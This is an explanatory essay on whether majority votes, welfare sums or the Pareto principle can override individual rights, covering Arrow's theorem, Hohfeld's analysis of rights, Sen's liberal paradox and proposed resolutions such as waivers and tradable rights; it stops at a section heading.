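# Whether Votes and Welfare Sums Can Override Individual Rights

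## What are collective decision procedures and individual rights?

A collective decision procedure is a method for reaching one decision from the separate preferences, votes or interests of many people. Examples include elections, referendums, committee votes, and an official's calculation of the total benefits and harms of a new road to everyone living near it. An individual right is an entitlement that a single person holds, for instance to speak her mind or to decide what happens inside her own home. A group can follow its procedure correctly and still reach a decision that conflicts with a member's rights.

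The economist Amartya Sen used a deliberately trivial example to set out a common complaint that majority decision is illiberal. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he described a person who would rather have pink walls than white, in a community where most people would like her walls to be white. According to the complaint, society should let her have pink walls however many people prefer white. Whether she sleeps on her back or her belly is likewise her own affair, even if a majority has a view on it.

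Suppose the community votes anyway, and white wins. Does the vote make it permissible to force her to repaint? If not, could anything else make it permissible? Wall paint is a useful test because nobody's health or income depends on the colour, so the case against pink consists only of other people's wishes about how she lives. The answer may well be different when a life is at stake.

### From many preferences to one decision

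Social choice theory studies collective decision procedures. The eighteenth-century French thinkers Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. A preference profile is a list of every person's ranking of the options. Suppose five people live on the owner's street, including her, and the options are pink and white. In one possible profile, she ranks pink above white and her four neighbours rank white above pink. A social choice rule is any rule that turns a profile into a collective ranking or a chosen option.

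Majority rule is the most familiar of these. It selects whichever of two options more people prefer, so white wins here by four to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four requirements. The rule must give an answer for every possible combination of votes. It must treat all voters alike, so that nothing changes if two people exchange ballots, and it must treat both options alike. It must also respond to votes in the right direction, so that one person switching to an option is enough to break a tie in its favor.

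For electing a mayor, treating voters alike is plainly attractive. On the wall question it is the source of the trouble, because it forbids any rule that gives the owner more say over her own walls than the neighbour across the road has. A town could try to protect her by demanding a two-thirds vote before anyone's colour changes. That would give the existing colour a head start and so break the requirement to treat the options alike, much as the presumption of innocence does in a jury trial. (Four votes out of five would still defeat her.)

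A vote records which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. A welfare sum, the total of everyone's gains and losses, also reflects the strength of each preference. Suppose white walls would lower the owner's welfare by 10 units and raise each neighbour's by 1. With four neighbours, white produces a net loss of 6, so the sum favours pink even though the vote favoured white. With twenty neighbours, white produces a net gain of 10, so the sum favours white. On these numbers, the sum supports the owner's choice of pink only if she has fewer than ten neighbours.

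Such sums require a common unit for different people's welfare. Without one, someone could just as well record the owner's loss as 1 instead of 10 by changing her scale alone, and the four neighbours' gains would then exceed her loss by 3. Arrow thought that no common unit exists and that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen replied that such comparisons may be defensible when a planner is ranking outcomes by welfare, even if they have no place in an election.

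Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, define welfarism as the principle that policies should be evaluated only by their effects on people's utilities. A welfarist can care about privacy when assessing a law on internet security, but only because losing privacy makes people worse off, and gives the right itself no independent weight. Welfarism is broader than the welfare sum, since someone who ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person is also a welfarist.

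The Pareto principle requires much less than either majority rule or a welfare sum. It requires only that the collective decision rank one option above another when everyone prefers it. Chang (2000) observes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that economists normally assume any reasonable notion of social welfare conforms to this principle. It looks harmless to rights because a single dissenter, such as the owner of the pink walls, is enough to keep it from applying. Sen's theorem therefore came as a surprise, because it shows that even this principle can conflict with a very small set of rights.

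### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

With three options, majority rule can fail to produce a ranking at all. Condorcet published the discovery in 1785. Take a committee of three people choosing a colour for a shared stairwell, over which none of them has any private right:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | pink | white | green |
| Ben | white | green | pink |
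| Cara | green | pink | white |

Ana and Cara prefer pink to white, Ana and Ben prefer white to green, and Ben and Cara prefer green to pink. Each voter ranks the colours consistently, yet the majority preferences form a cycle, so every colour loses to another by two to one. If the committee votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining colour, whoever picks the first pair can decide which colour wins. Green wins if the first vote is pink against white, pink wins if it is white against green, and white wins if it is green against pink.

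Cycles are a problem for anyone who would set aside a right in the name of what the majority wants, because there may be no single thing that the majority wants. It is less clear how often they arise. If all profiles were equally likely, cycles would be probable in large electorates, but fairly small departures from that assumption can make them much rarer, according to work surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur when the options lie along one scale, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite. A yes-or-no vote on one person's right cannot cycle either, because it has only two options. Cycles are a reason to be careful with claims about the popular will, but only a weak reason to distrust every vote.

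Arrow showed that the difficulty extends well beyond majority rule. He laid down five conditions for turning individual rankings into a collective one:

- The rule must accept any profile of rankings (universal domain).
- It must always yield a complete ranking without cycles or other inconsistencies (ordering).
- It must obey the Pareto principle.
- Its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
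- No one person's preferences may always prevail (non-dictatorship).

With at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only the ordering condition. The Borda rule, which scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others, meets the ordering condition but violates independence.

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible. Sen concluded only that rankings alone carry too little information for a satisfactory decision. Later results support him at least in showing that the welfare sum satisfies the counterparts of all five conditions once a rule may compare gains and losses between people. Neither reading settles anything about rights, because Arrow's conditions do not refer to what the options are about. They apply in the same way to a decision about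 a tax rate and a decision about the inside of someone's house.

### What a right is

The standard analysis of rights comes from Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist who broke them down into four components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) briefly defines each.

A person has a *claim* when someone else owes her a duty. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes her a duty to pay them. A child has a claim against abuse because everyone owes her a duty not to abuse her.

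A *liberty*, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty. Someone is at liberty to paint her bedroom red if she has no duty not to. A liberty alone gives little protection. Thomas Hobbes imagined a state of nature, without law or government, in which everyone is at liberty to defend herself but nobody has a duty not to attack her.

A *power* is an ability to change one's own or another person's claims, duties and so on. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a new duty. A householder who invites a neighbour in removes the neighbour's duty to stay out.

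A person has an *immunity* when someone else lacks the power to change her position. Under the Constitution, the United States Congress cannot impose on citizens a duty to kneel daily before a cross, and this immunity is a core element of their religious freedom.

The owner of the pink walls presumably has a liberty to paint them, a claim that her neighbours not paint them, and a power to let someone else choose the colour. She may also have an immunity against the community's vote, which means that the vote cannot change any of these rights. If she lacks that immunity, a vote for white walls can end her liberty to keep them pink and give her a duty to paint them white. A neighbour who then complains about the pink is complaining about something the owner is no longer free to do.

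An immunity holds only against particular parties. A constitution denies Congress the power to impose religious duties, but people can amend the constitution. Whether someone has a legal immunity also doesn't settle whether they have a moral one. If a town's charter allows votes on wall colours, a homeowner has no legal immunity against such a vote, but her neighbours might still wrong her by using the charter.

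Rights can also be negative or positive, a distinction Pattanaik and Xu take from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A negative right, such as the right not to be arrested without a proper warrant, requires other people not to do certain things. A positive right requires them to do something. For example, children's right to free elementary education obliges the state to establish schools within a reasonable distance. Pattanaik and Xu concede that the distinction rests more on intuition than on logic, since one can redescribe a duty to act as a duty not to refrain from acting.

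The distinction still matters for voting because a majority can respect the owner's negative right by leaving her walls alone, but to respect a child's right to schooling it has to raise money and decide how to spend it. There may not be enough money to fulfill all such rights. Some writers use this contrast to argue that only negative rights are firm enough to bind a majority. The contrast is weaker when enforcement is included, because police and courts also cost money, and a legal system that protects people from assault may cost more than a system of welfare payments.

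### Three things that "override" can mean

People say a right is overridden when a gain in welfare outweighs it, when a majority outvotes the person who holds it, or when the holder gives it up. These three cases require quite different arguments.

The best-known case of a right being outweighed comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A child will soon die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach belongs to a man who is out of town and keeps it in a locked box on his back porch. Thomson held in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) that it is permissible to break open the box. In her terminology, people *infringe* a right when they bring about something the holder has a right not to have happen, and they *violate* it only if doing so is wrong. Those who rescue the child therefore infringe the man's property rights without violating them.

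One might answer that the drug's owner never had a right covering this case, only a right that nobody take his drug unless a child needs it to live. Thomson objects that the rescuers must afterwards offer to pay at least part of the cost of the box and the drug, which is hard to explain if he had no right in the matter. This argument is good but not decisive, since some philosophers still defend finely qualified rights that never conflict.

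Some rights take more to outweigh than others. In Thomson's view, the child's need overrides the owner's claim to the box and its contents, but it would not override his right not to be killed. If the rescuers reach the owner by telephone and he refuses, going ahead seems more suspect, and she suggested that this has to do with how much the property means to him. Surely one may snap a man's toothpick to save a life even if he refuses just to be difficult, but destroying the last photograph of his dead mother is harder to justify. The philosopher Alec Walen, a critic of this approach, calls it the "infringement model" in 3:16 AM's *On Permissible Killing*. Under this model, an agent may override a right when the good at stake is large enough to make doing so the lesser evil.

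Outvoting someone does not require a large benefit. If the four neighbours' vote makes it permissible to repaint the owner's walls, it does so because of how the community reached its decision. That would hold even if each neighbour barely cared and the welfare sum favoured pink. A defender of the vote therefore has to explain why the neighbours have authority over this question. The size of the benefit cannot explain it, and in this case the benefit is smaller than the loss.

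A right-holder can waive her right, which means giving it up. If the owner tells her neighbours to go ahead with the white paint, they infringe no right of hers by doing so. In the strict sense, a decision overrides a right only if it makes an infringement permissible. A waiver therefore does not override the right, and it leaves no right for a vote or a welfare sum to override.

Votes are easily mistaken for waivers because voting resembles consenting. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick regarded rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, and held that redistributive taxation violates them. But Thomson noted that he could hardly object to such a tax if the citizens had unanimously requested it. A unanimous request includes a waiver from everyone whose money the state takes, while a majority's request includes waivers only from the majority. Likewise,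 the four neighbours can each waive their rights over their own walls, but none of them can waive hers. The vote could count as her waiver only if she had agreed beforehand to accept the result. Even that agreement would not cover every right. For example, many people think that nobody can waive the right not to be enslaved.

### Justified acts and legitimate decisions

Thomson's rescuers hold no office and take no vote. Their actions are justified because the reasons for them are good enough. A decision is legitimate, by contrast, when its makers had the standing to impose it, whether or not it was the best one available. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the political philosopher A. John Simmons treats the merits of having a state and the state's right to rule as separate questions. David Copp's *The Idea of a Legitimate State* describes the problem of legitimacy as partly one of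 explaining how a state could be morally entitled to impose and enforce its law throughout its territory.

If a properly elected council, acting within its powers, passed a foolish ordinance about house paint, the decision would be legitimate even though the reasons for it were poor. Neighbors with excellent taste may be right that a house would look better white and still have no authority to tell the owner to paint it.

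An individual right can likewise protect a bad choice. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the example of antiwar protesters who organise a rowdy demonstration near a Remembrance Day service. On his view, they may be acting badly and still have a right not to be stopped. So even if a majority proves that the owner's choice is bad, it has not yet shown that it may reverse that choice.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a legitimate decision binds the person on the losing side. On the traditional account, which Copp sets out before giving his own, a state's legitimacy goes together with its subjects' obligation to obey the law. In Hohfeld's terms, the council has a power, and its ordinance gives the owner a duty to repaint. On a weaker view, the council has only a liberty to enforce its decisions, so neither fining her nor her refusal to repaint would be wrong.

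## Can a minimal right conflict with what everyone prefers?

Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can rank options for every possible preference profile, always follow unanimous preferences, and also give even two people the final say over one small matter each. A community that follows only unanimous preferences can therefore still threaten someone's rights, even though the owner of the pink walls can block any unanimous preference for white.

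### The three conditions

Sen's theorem concerns rules that turn a preference profile into a collective ranking. It places three demands on them:

- The rule must accept every profile, as in Arrow's theorem (unrestricted domain).
- It must obey the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each be decisive over at least one pair of options (minimal liberty).

A person is decisive over two options when the collective ranking must place whichever one she prefers above the other, whatever everyone else wants. Each option is a complete description of how things might turn out. The owner of the walls would be decisive over two options that differ only in whether her walls are pink or white.

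Sen started from a stronger condition that gave everyone such a pair, and then showed that two right-holders are enough to produce the conflict. One is not enough, because a rule that made a single person decisive over everything would satisfy the other two conditions. Minimal liberty excludes such a dictator by requiring a second right-holder, so the theorem needs no separate condition against dictatorship.

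Almost everyone who believes in individual rights would want more than minimal liberty. But the theorem applies widely because this condition is so weak. Any fuller list of rights that makes two people decisive in this way also satisfies minimal liberty, so it leads to the same conflict.

### One copy of a book

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two people whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or no one does.

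| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | no one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | no one reads |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but if someone must, he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to read it.

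Suppose that society makes Prude decisive over whether he reads the book or no one does, and makes Lewd decisive over whether he reads it or no one does. The collective ranking then has to satisfy the following:

1. Prude prefers no one reading the book to reading it himself. He is decisive over this pair, so "no one reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd prefers reading the book to no one reading it. He is decisive over this pair, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "no one reads".
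3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle places "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

The ranking now runs in a circle. Lewd reading the book ranks above no one reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it, which ranks above Lewd reading it. Whichever option society picks, another ranks above it. If Lewd gets the book, both men would have preferred Prude to get it. If Prude gets it, he has to read a book he had a right not to read. If society locks the book away, it stops Lewd from reading it, which he had a right to do.

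The unanimous preference in step 3 is not consent. Prude would rather read the book himself than have Lewd read it, but he has not agreed to read it, and he would most like no one to read it. Neither man has waived any right, unlike citizens who unanimously request a tax.

Most profiles cause no conflict. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book and neither would object. Two people can rank three options, without ties, in 36 different combinations. With these two rights, only two of the 36 produce a circle, the one in the table and the one that reverses both men's rankings. This shows how much the conflict depends on the condition of unrestricted domain, which requires the rule to handle all 36 combinations. The count doesn't estimate how often such conflicts happen in life, where some preferences are far more common than others.

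### The general proof

The argument does not depend on the book. If Dora is decisive over one pair of options and Emil over another, their pairs can be related in three ways, and each allows a profile for which no ranking meets the conditions.

Suppose Dora and Emil are both decisive over the same pair, *x* and *y*. If Dora prefers *x* and Emil prefers *y*, the ranking would have to place each option above the other, which is impossible even without the Pareto principle.

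Next, suppose the pairs share one option, so that Dora is decisive over *x* and *y*, and Emil over *x* and *z*. From best to worst, Dora ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*, and Emil ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. Everyone else prefers *y* to *z*. Dora's right puts *x* above *y*, the Pareto principle puts *y* above *z*, and Emil's right puts *z* above *x*. This is the book example again, where *x* means no one reads the book, *y* means Prude reads it, and *z* means Lewd reads it.

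Finally, suppose the pairs have no option in common. Dora is decisive over *x* and *y*, and Emil over *z* and *w*. Let their rankings be:

- Dora: *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*
- Emil: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

Suppose everyone else, like Dora and Emil, prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*. Dora's right puts *x* above *y*, unanimity puts *y* above *z*, Emil's right puts *z* above *w*, and unanimity puts *w* above *x*, so the ranking is circular.

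For a slightly contrived example of this case, suppose a village will build either a hall, which would look onto Dora's walls, or a park, which would look onto Emil's fence. If it builds the hall, the only remaining choice is whether Dora's walls are pink (*x*) or white (*y*). If it builds the park, the only remaining choice is whether Emil's fence is green (*z*) or brown (*w*). Dora likes pink walls but cannot bear green fences, and Emil likes green fences but cannot bear pink walls. Both therefore prefer the park with a brown fence (*w*) to the hall with pink walls (*x*), and the hall with white walls (*y*) to the park with a green fence (*z*). No ranking of the four plans can respect both of these shared preferences and also let Dora and Emil each decide the color of their own paint.

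The rule must accept all of these profiles, so no rule can meet all three conditions. Adding more options does not change this, because the circle remains wherever people rank the new ones.

The proof uses each right in only one direction, so Sen stated an even weaker version, in which one person can secure *x* over *y* and another can secure *z* over *w*, but neither can insist on the reverse. The conflict remains as long as *x* and *z* are different options and so are *y* and *w*. In the book example, a right for Lewd to read the book when otherwise no one would, and a right for Prude to refuse it, are enough to produce the conflict. If both men had only a right to refuse, both rights would secure the same option, that no one reads the book, and no circle could form. A circle also could not form if both had only a right to read.

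### Why the ways around Arrow's theorem do not help

Three well-known responses to Arrow's theorem all fail for Sen's, even though the two theorems look related.

One approach is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda rule does. In the book example, an option scores two points for each first place and one for each second place, so "Prude reads" gets three points, "no one reads" gets two and "Lewd reads" gets one. This ranking has no circle and respects the unanimous preference. But it overrides both rights, because it places Prude reading above no one reading, against Prude's wishes, and no one reading above Lewd reading, against Lewd's.

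Abandoning independence does not remove the conflict, because Sen's proof applies the conditions directly to one profile at a time, without considering how the rule would have ranked the options if people had held other preferences. Decisiveness does include a small piece of independence, because the ranking of Lewd's pair depends only on Lewd's view of that pair, but it does not restrict the basis on which the rule ranks every other pair.

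Arrow also requires a fully consistent ranking. If *a* ties with *b* and *b* ties with *c*, for instance, then *a* must tie with *c*. Without this requirement, one could adopt a rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone prefers it, and otherwise declares a tie. For the book, that rule puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads" and ties "no one reads" with both. These ties are inconsistent, but the rule never produces a circle, always leaves at least one option that nothing beats, and makes nobody a dictator. It still fails minimal liberty, because it declares a tie between Prude reading and no one reading even though Prude prefers that no one read. Sen's theorem applies to this rule because it requires only that the ranking not run in a circle, not that ties be consistent.

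The remaining way out, comparing the sizes of different people's gains and losses, lets a welfare sum escape Arrow's theorem but cannot protect both men's rights. A welfare sum must place "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", since both men are better off with the former. If it also places "Prude reads" above "no one reads", it overrides Prude's right. If it places "no one reads" on top, "Lewd reads" comes last and it overrides Lewd's right. (A tie at the top overrides both.) Measuring how strongly each man feels can therefore determine only whose right is overridden. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) introduced the liberal paradox, as economists often call his theorem, as a case where social choice may require other information besides comparisons of welfare.

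This makes the theorem more troubling than Sen's initial complaint about majorities. A constitution can guard against majorities by requiring a larger share of the vote, up to unanimity. The Pareto principle applies only when everyone has the same preference, yet it still conflicts with minimal liberty. Majority rule, the Borda rule and the welfare sum all satisfy the Pareto principle, so none of them can guarantee even two tiny rights. Welfarists who accept the principle face the same limit, however they weigh one person's welfare against another's.

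### Collective judgments about facts

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that the conflict extends beyond preferences and quarrels over a single copy of a book. It also arises in groups that accept or reject propositions instead of ranking options, such as an expert committee or a court.

In their main example, a committee has to judge whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, whether emissions above the threshold would lead to global warming, and whether there will be global warming. Half the members are experts on emissions and the other half on the climate's response. The committee lets each half settle its own subject and also promises to respect any unanimous judgment.

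| Members | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are above it, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | yes | no | no |
| Experts on the climate's response | no | yes | no |

Each member's judgments are consistent. Yet if the committee follows both its experts and its members' unanimous judgment, it must accept that emissions are above the threshold, that such emissions lead to warming, and that there will be no warming.

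Dietrich and List proved that this happens whenever the propositions have certain logical links. Two propositions are linked if one can affirm or deny each of them so that some further set of judgments is compatible with either choice alone but not with both together. Here the further set contains just the denial of warming. Someone who denies warming can believe that emissions are above the threshold or that such emissions would cause warming, but not both. If every two propositions on the group's agenda are linked in this way, then no rule that accepts all consistent judgments can give two people one proposition each to decide, respect unanimity and always produce consistent results.

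The proof follows the same pattern as the example. Suppose everyone accepts the further set, one right-holder also accepts the first proposition, the other also accepts the second, and everyone else also accepts one of the two. The group must then accept the first proposition because of one person's right, the second because of the other's, and the further set because everyone accepts it. Together, these are inconsistent. Sen's theorem is a special case in which the propositions have the form "*x* is preferable to *y*". The result also holds when the rights belong to two separate subgroups, even if a subgroup gets its way only when all its members agree.

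To take scarcity out of the book example, they gave Prude and Lewd a copy each. Lewd wants to read his copy and, if he does, wants Prude to read too. Prude wants neither of them to read, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read as well so that he knows what Lewd has seen. Lewd's right means that he reads, and Prude's right means that Prude does not, but both want Prude to read if Lewd does. These three conditions cannot all be met, even though each has his own copy.

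Factual judgments, unlike wishes, can be true or false. Dietrich and List point out that a committee choosing between expert rights and unanimity can therefore ask which would be more reliable, and that the answer depends on how competent the members are and how independently they judge. In the climate example, it is easy to imagine experts deserving priority. Suppose that each half is right about its own subject nine times in ten, and that the other half's opinion on that subject is worthless. Then the chance that both expert judgments are true, and therefore that there will be warming, is at least 80 per cent, even though every member rejects that conclusion. The unanimous judgment rests on each half's mistakes about the other's field. Reliability can't settle the case of Prude and Lewd, because the choice there depends on how much liberty is worth compared with other values.

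Dietrich and List also identified circumstances in which the conflict cannot arise. One is when a member adopts everyone else's judgments on the subjects that belong to them. Her judgments then include everything the group accepts by right or unanimously, and since hers are consistent, so are the group's. The conflict is also avoided when one member forms no opinion on other people's subjects, provided the rights are compatible with one another and the group may leave some propositions undecided. Without either kind of member, different people's rights have to concern matters with no logical links between them. Dietrich and List think this is rare, and they warn that a group cannot count on having either kind of member.

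The economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani proved a different impossibility result in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2020), without assuming at the outset that anyone is decisive. Their principle, which they trace to John Stuart Mill, is that society should not penalise a person after a change in her situation that affects nobody else. Any rule that respects both unanimity and this principle in its general form must be dictatorial.

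The welfare sum is one rule that can break the principle. In the earlier wall example, the sum favoured pink because the owner's gain of 10 units outweighed her four neighbours' combined 4 units. Now suppose the owner falls into a depression, which lowers her welfare from 20 to 12 if her walls are pink and from 10 to 9 if they are white. She still prefers pink, and her neighbours' welfare is unchanged. But she now gains only 3 units from pink, so the sum favours white.

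I find no reason in this result for giving up ordinary rights, because the general principle reaches so far.

It applies to a choice between two tax rates as much as to the colour of someone's bedroom. A person can believe that the owner should decide the colour of her own walls without believing that no change in her fortunes may ever turn a public decision against her. Sen's theorem is harder to reject on these grounds because it assumes so little.

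### What the theorem proves

Sen proved that three conditions are incompatible, but his proof leaves open which one to drop. Someone who is sure that society should always follow unanimous preferences can conclude that even tiny rights must sometimes yield, and someone who is sure of the rights can just as validly conclude that unanimous preferences sometimes should not prevail. Sen's own view is closer to the second. He took the theorem to show that the Pareto principle, which many economists had regarded as an expression of individual liberty, can have deeply illiberal consequences. Dietrich and List count him among those who would let rights prevail over unanimity. They suggest defending that position on the grounds that some unanimous judgments rest on motives that disregard other people's rights.

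The theorem also doesn't show that markets fail. Economists have proved that competitive markets lead to outcomes that can't be improved for everyone at once, but the standard proofs assume that people care only about what they themselves consume. Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads, so those proofs don't apply to them. When people care only about their own affairs, such as what they themselves read, free choice can satisfy the Pareto principle. Whether Prude and Lewd could reach agreement by trading their rights is a separate question.

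Most critics have accepted the proof but attacked its description of liberty. The economists Hillinger and Lapham argued in 1971 that liberalism includes no general presumption in favour of free choice once a person's choices affect others' welfare. Since Lewd's reading upsets Prude, they thought, no liberal principle gives Lewd alone the right to decide. Sen conceded in reply that the theorem's practical importance depends on how one interprets liberalism, but he called their version an "empty box". It would protect a person's freedom to read a book, wear a dress or express a view only as long as nobody objected. When nobody objects, he argued, the Pareto principle already requires everything their version does. He added that their version offers nothing to minorities or to anyone who wants privacy.

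That reply seems right. If a neighbour's annoyance were enough to remove a choice from the private sphere, the owner of the pink walls would lose her right to choose the colour whenever a neighbour disliked it. But Sen's reply does not show that having a right is well described as being decisive over a pair of options, and one can reject both Hillinger and Lapham's liberalism and his.

Pressler (1987), in *Rights and Social Choice*, took that position further. He argued that the theorem does not establish any conflict between libertarianism and the Pareto principle, and that Sen also misinterpreted other theorems he used to show that one exists. He claimed that whenever Sen blames such a conflict for a troubling result, the better explanation is that the theorem either constrains the form of the social choice rule too strongly or relies on an unacceptable account of individual rights.

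The book example gives some support to the complaint about rights. In ordinary life, Prude's right not to read is a right to leave the book closed. Leaving it closed does not ensure the outcome "no one reads", because Lewd may pick the book up. Sen's condition instead gives Prude control over how society ranks two complete outcomes, one of which includes what Lewd does. Nozick rejected this picture because he thought rights limit the choices open to society and are not part of its ranking.

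Still, objecting to the description of rights does not change the preferences. If Prude leaves the book closed and Lewd reads it, each has done only what he was entitled to do, but both would have preferred that Prude read it instead. An official who must always follow unanimous preferences would have a reason to take the book from Lewd and make Prude read it. Anyone who thinks she should leave them both alone has to explain why their shared preference does not give her the authority to intervene.

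Changing the conception of freedom does not necessarily remove the conflict either. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican conception, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. Christian List's article *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* formalises this idea as a condition that closely resembles Sen's minimal liberty and leads to a similar conflict with the Pareto principle. List also argues that republicans cannot easily avoid the conflict by assuming that the preferences that cause it will not occur. Republicans have good reason not to rely on that assumption, since someone whose freedom lasts only while her neighbours happen to be tolerant still depends on their goodwill.

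## Does the conflict disappear if rights can be traded or meddlesome preferences ignored?

The circle in Sen's book example depends on both men insisting on their rights and on society counting everything they want, including what each wants the other to read. The conflict might therefore go away if people could give up their rights, or if society ignored meddlesome preferences, those about how other people live their own lives.

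### Gibbard's rule for giving up a right

Prude has a right to refuse the book, but refusing does him no good because Lewd will then use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that a right should lapse when its holder would gain nothing by insisting on it. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, quote his view that "a person's rights are his to use or bargain away as he sees fit".

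Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, sets out Gibbard's rule formally. Suppose a person has a right to *x* over *y*. He waives it if there is some other option *z* that meets two conditions:

- He likes *z* no better than *y*.
- A chain of steps leads society from *x* to *z*, and each step rests either on someone else's right or on a unanimous preference.

If Prude uses his right not to read the book, no one reads it, and Lewd's right then leads to Lewd reading it. Prude likes that less than reading the book himself, so he waives his right. Lewd keeps his right to read the book when otherwise no one would, because no one reading is his last choice and using the right cannot leave him with anything worse. Lewd's right puts "Lewd reads" above "no one reads", and the unanimous preference puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". These rankings no longer form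 a circle, and Prude reads the book.

Gibbard's rule works for every preference profile, always obeys the Pareto principle, and still gives everyone some rights. But under the rule, Prude counts as having waived his right solely because of how he ranks the options, so an official who followed it would hand him the book without asking him. His ranking gives him a reason to agree to read the book, but people often refuse things they have a reason to agree to.

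The rule also makes rights depend on which other options are available. Suppose the only copy is somewhere that Prude can reach and Lewd cannot. Prude then has nothing to fear from refusing, so he keeps his right and no one reads. Once Lewd can reach the book too, the rule selects "Prude reads", so adding an option that society doesn't choose has changed the choice. Karni proved that avoiding this dependence limits the rights a rule can grant. Suppose a rule works for every profile, satisfies the Pareto principle, depends only on preferences among the available options, and does not change its choice when unchosen options disappear. If it gives one person even a single right of Gibbard's kind, it cannot give anyone else such rights over everything that concerns only himself. Karni worried that this dependence would make justice relative to the available options. The objection seems fairly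 weak, since what people are willing to give up normally depends on what would happen otherwise.

His other, more serious objection uses Gibbard's courtship example, which has the same structure as the book example. Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. Edwin has a right to stay single, and Angelina has a right to marry the judge. If both are honest, Edwin has no reason to fear that she will marry the judge, so he keeps his right and everyone stays single. But if Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin's right counts as waived under the rule, and he has to marry her.

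In the same way, a Lewd with no interest in the book could make Prude read it by pretending to want it. Edwin can respond by lying too, claiming he would rather see Angelina marry the judge than marry her himself. That restores his right, and she ends up with the judge unless she tells the truth again. Karni doubted whether a result that depends on threats, counter-threats and cheating could count as just. In a real wedding, the registrar would ask Edwin whether he consents, and he could say no.

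### A contract between Prude and Lewd

The economist James Buchanan took the more natural view that rights-holders can trade. Prude promises to read the book, and Lewd promises not to. Both prefer this to the outcome without a deal, and this time Prude has agreed to read it.

Harel and Nitzan described the solution in 1987 as a trade in the rights themselves. The book example shows why two people might want to trade. Prude has more at stake in Lewd's right, which covers Prude's first and last choices, than in his own, which covers his first and second. Lewd also has more at stake in Prude's right, which covers Lewd's first and last choices, than in his own, which covers his second and last. If they swap, Prude decides between Lewd reading and no one reading, and picks no one. Lewd decides between Prude reading and no one reading, and picks Prude. The collective ranking becomes "Prude reads",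 "no one reads", "Lewd reads", which contains no circle and agrees with the unanimous preference for Prude reading over Lewd reading.

Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, deny that this trade has any claim to be a libertarian solution. Their objection is understandable, since the swap gives Lewd authority over Prude's reading. Sen's critics think he is the illiberal one. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a history of the debate, traces that charge from Hillinger and Lapham in 1971 to Buchanan in 1996. Banning two adults from making a deal about a novel also restricts their freedom.

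Sen pointed out that the deal would be hard to enforce, so he had no need to ban it. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would prefer to stop reading it himself. Someone would have to check that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages, and a state that could do that would be a greater danger to liberty than the original problem. Prude could prove that he was reading by reading aloud to Lewd, but then Lewd would learn what was in the book too. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) considers how the state would enforce Lewd's promise. If Lewd picks up the book a week later, the state will order him to pay Prude a penalty and will imprison him if he refuses.

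The state also uses force to uphold ordinary contracts, including contracts to sell a house. This contract is unusual because the state would be using force to control what people read in private. So the enforcement objection is strong for this contract, but it doesn't count against every trade in rights. For example, if the owner of the pink walls accepts money to paint them white, anyone walking past can see whether she has done it.

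Sen also doubted that the two men would make the deal. Prude may dislike what Lewd reads and still think he should not bargain over it. Lewd may prefer to enjoy the book and leave Prude alone. A right to trade leads to the outcome both prefer only if they choose to trade.

This seems to me the decisive point, because it changes what the contract solution can prove.

If they don't trade and Lewd reads the book, an official bound by the Pareto principle would still have to step in, but a defender of free contract would surely tell her to stay out. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* accepts that when each person chooses among his own permitted actions, the result may be one everyone would rather have avoided. On this view, a unanimous preference is a good reason to offer a contract but gives nobody the authority to impose its terms. That means giving up the Pareto principle as a rule for officials,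 as Sen wanted.

### Rights that nobody can sell

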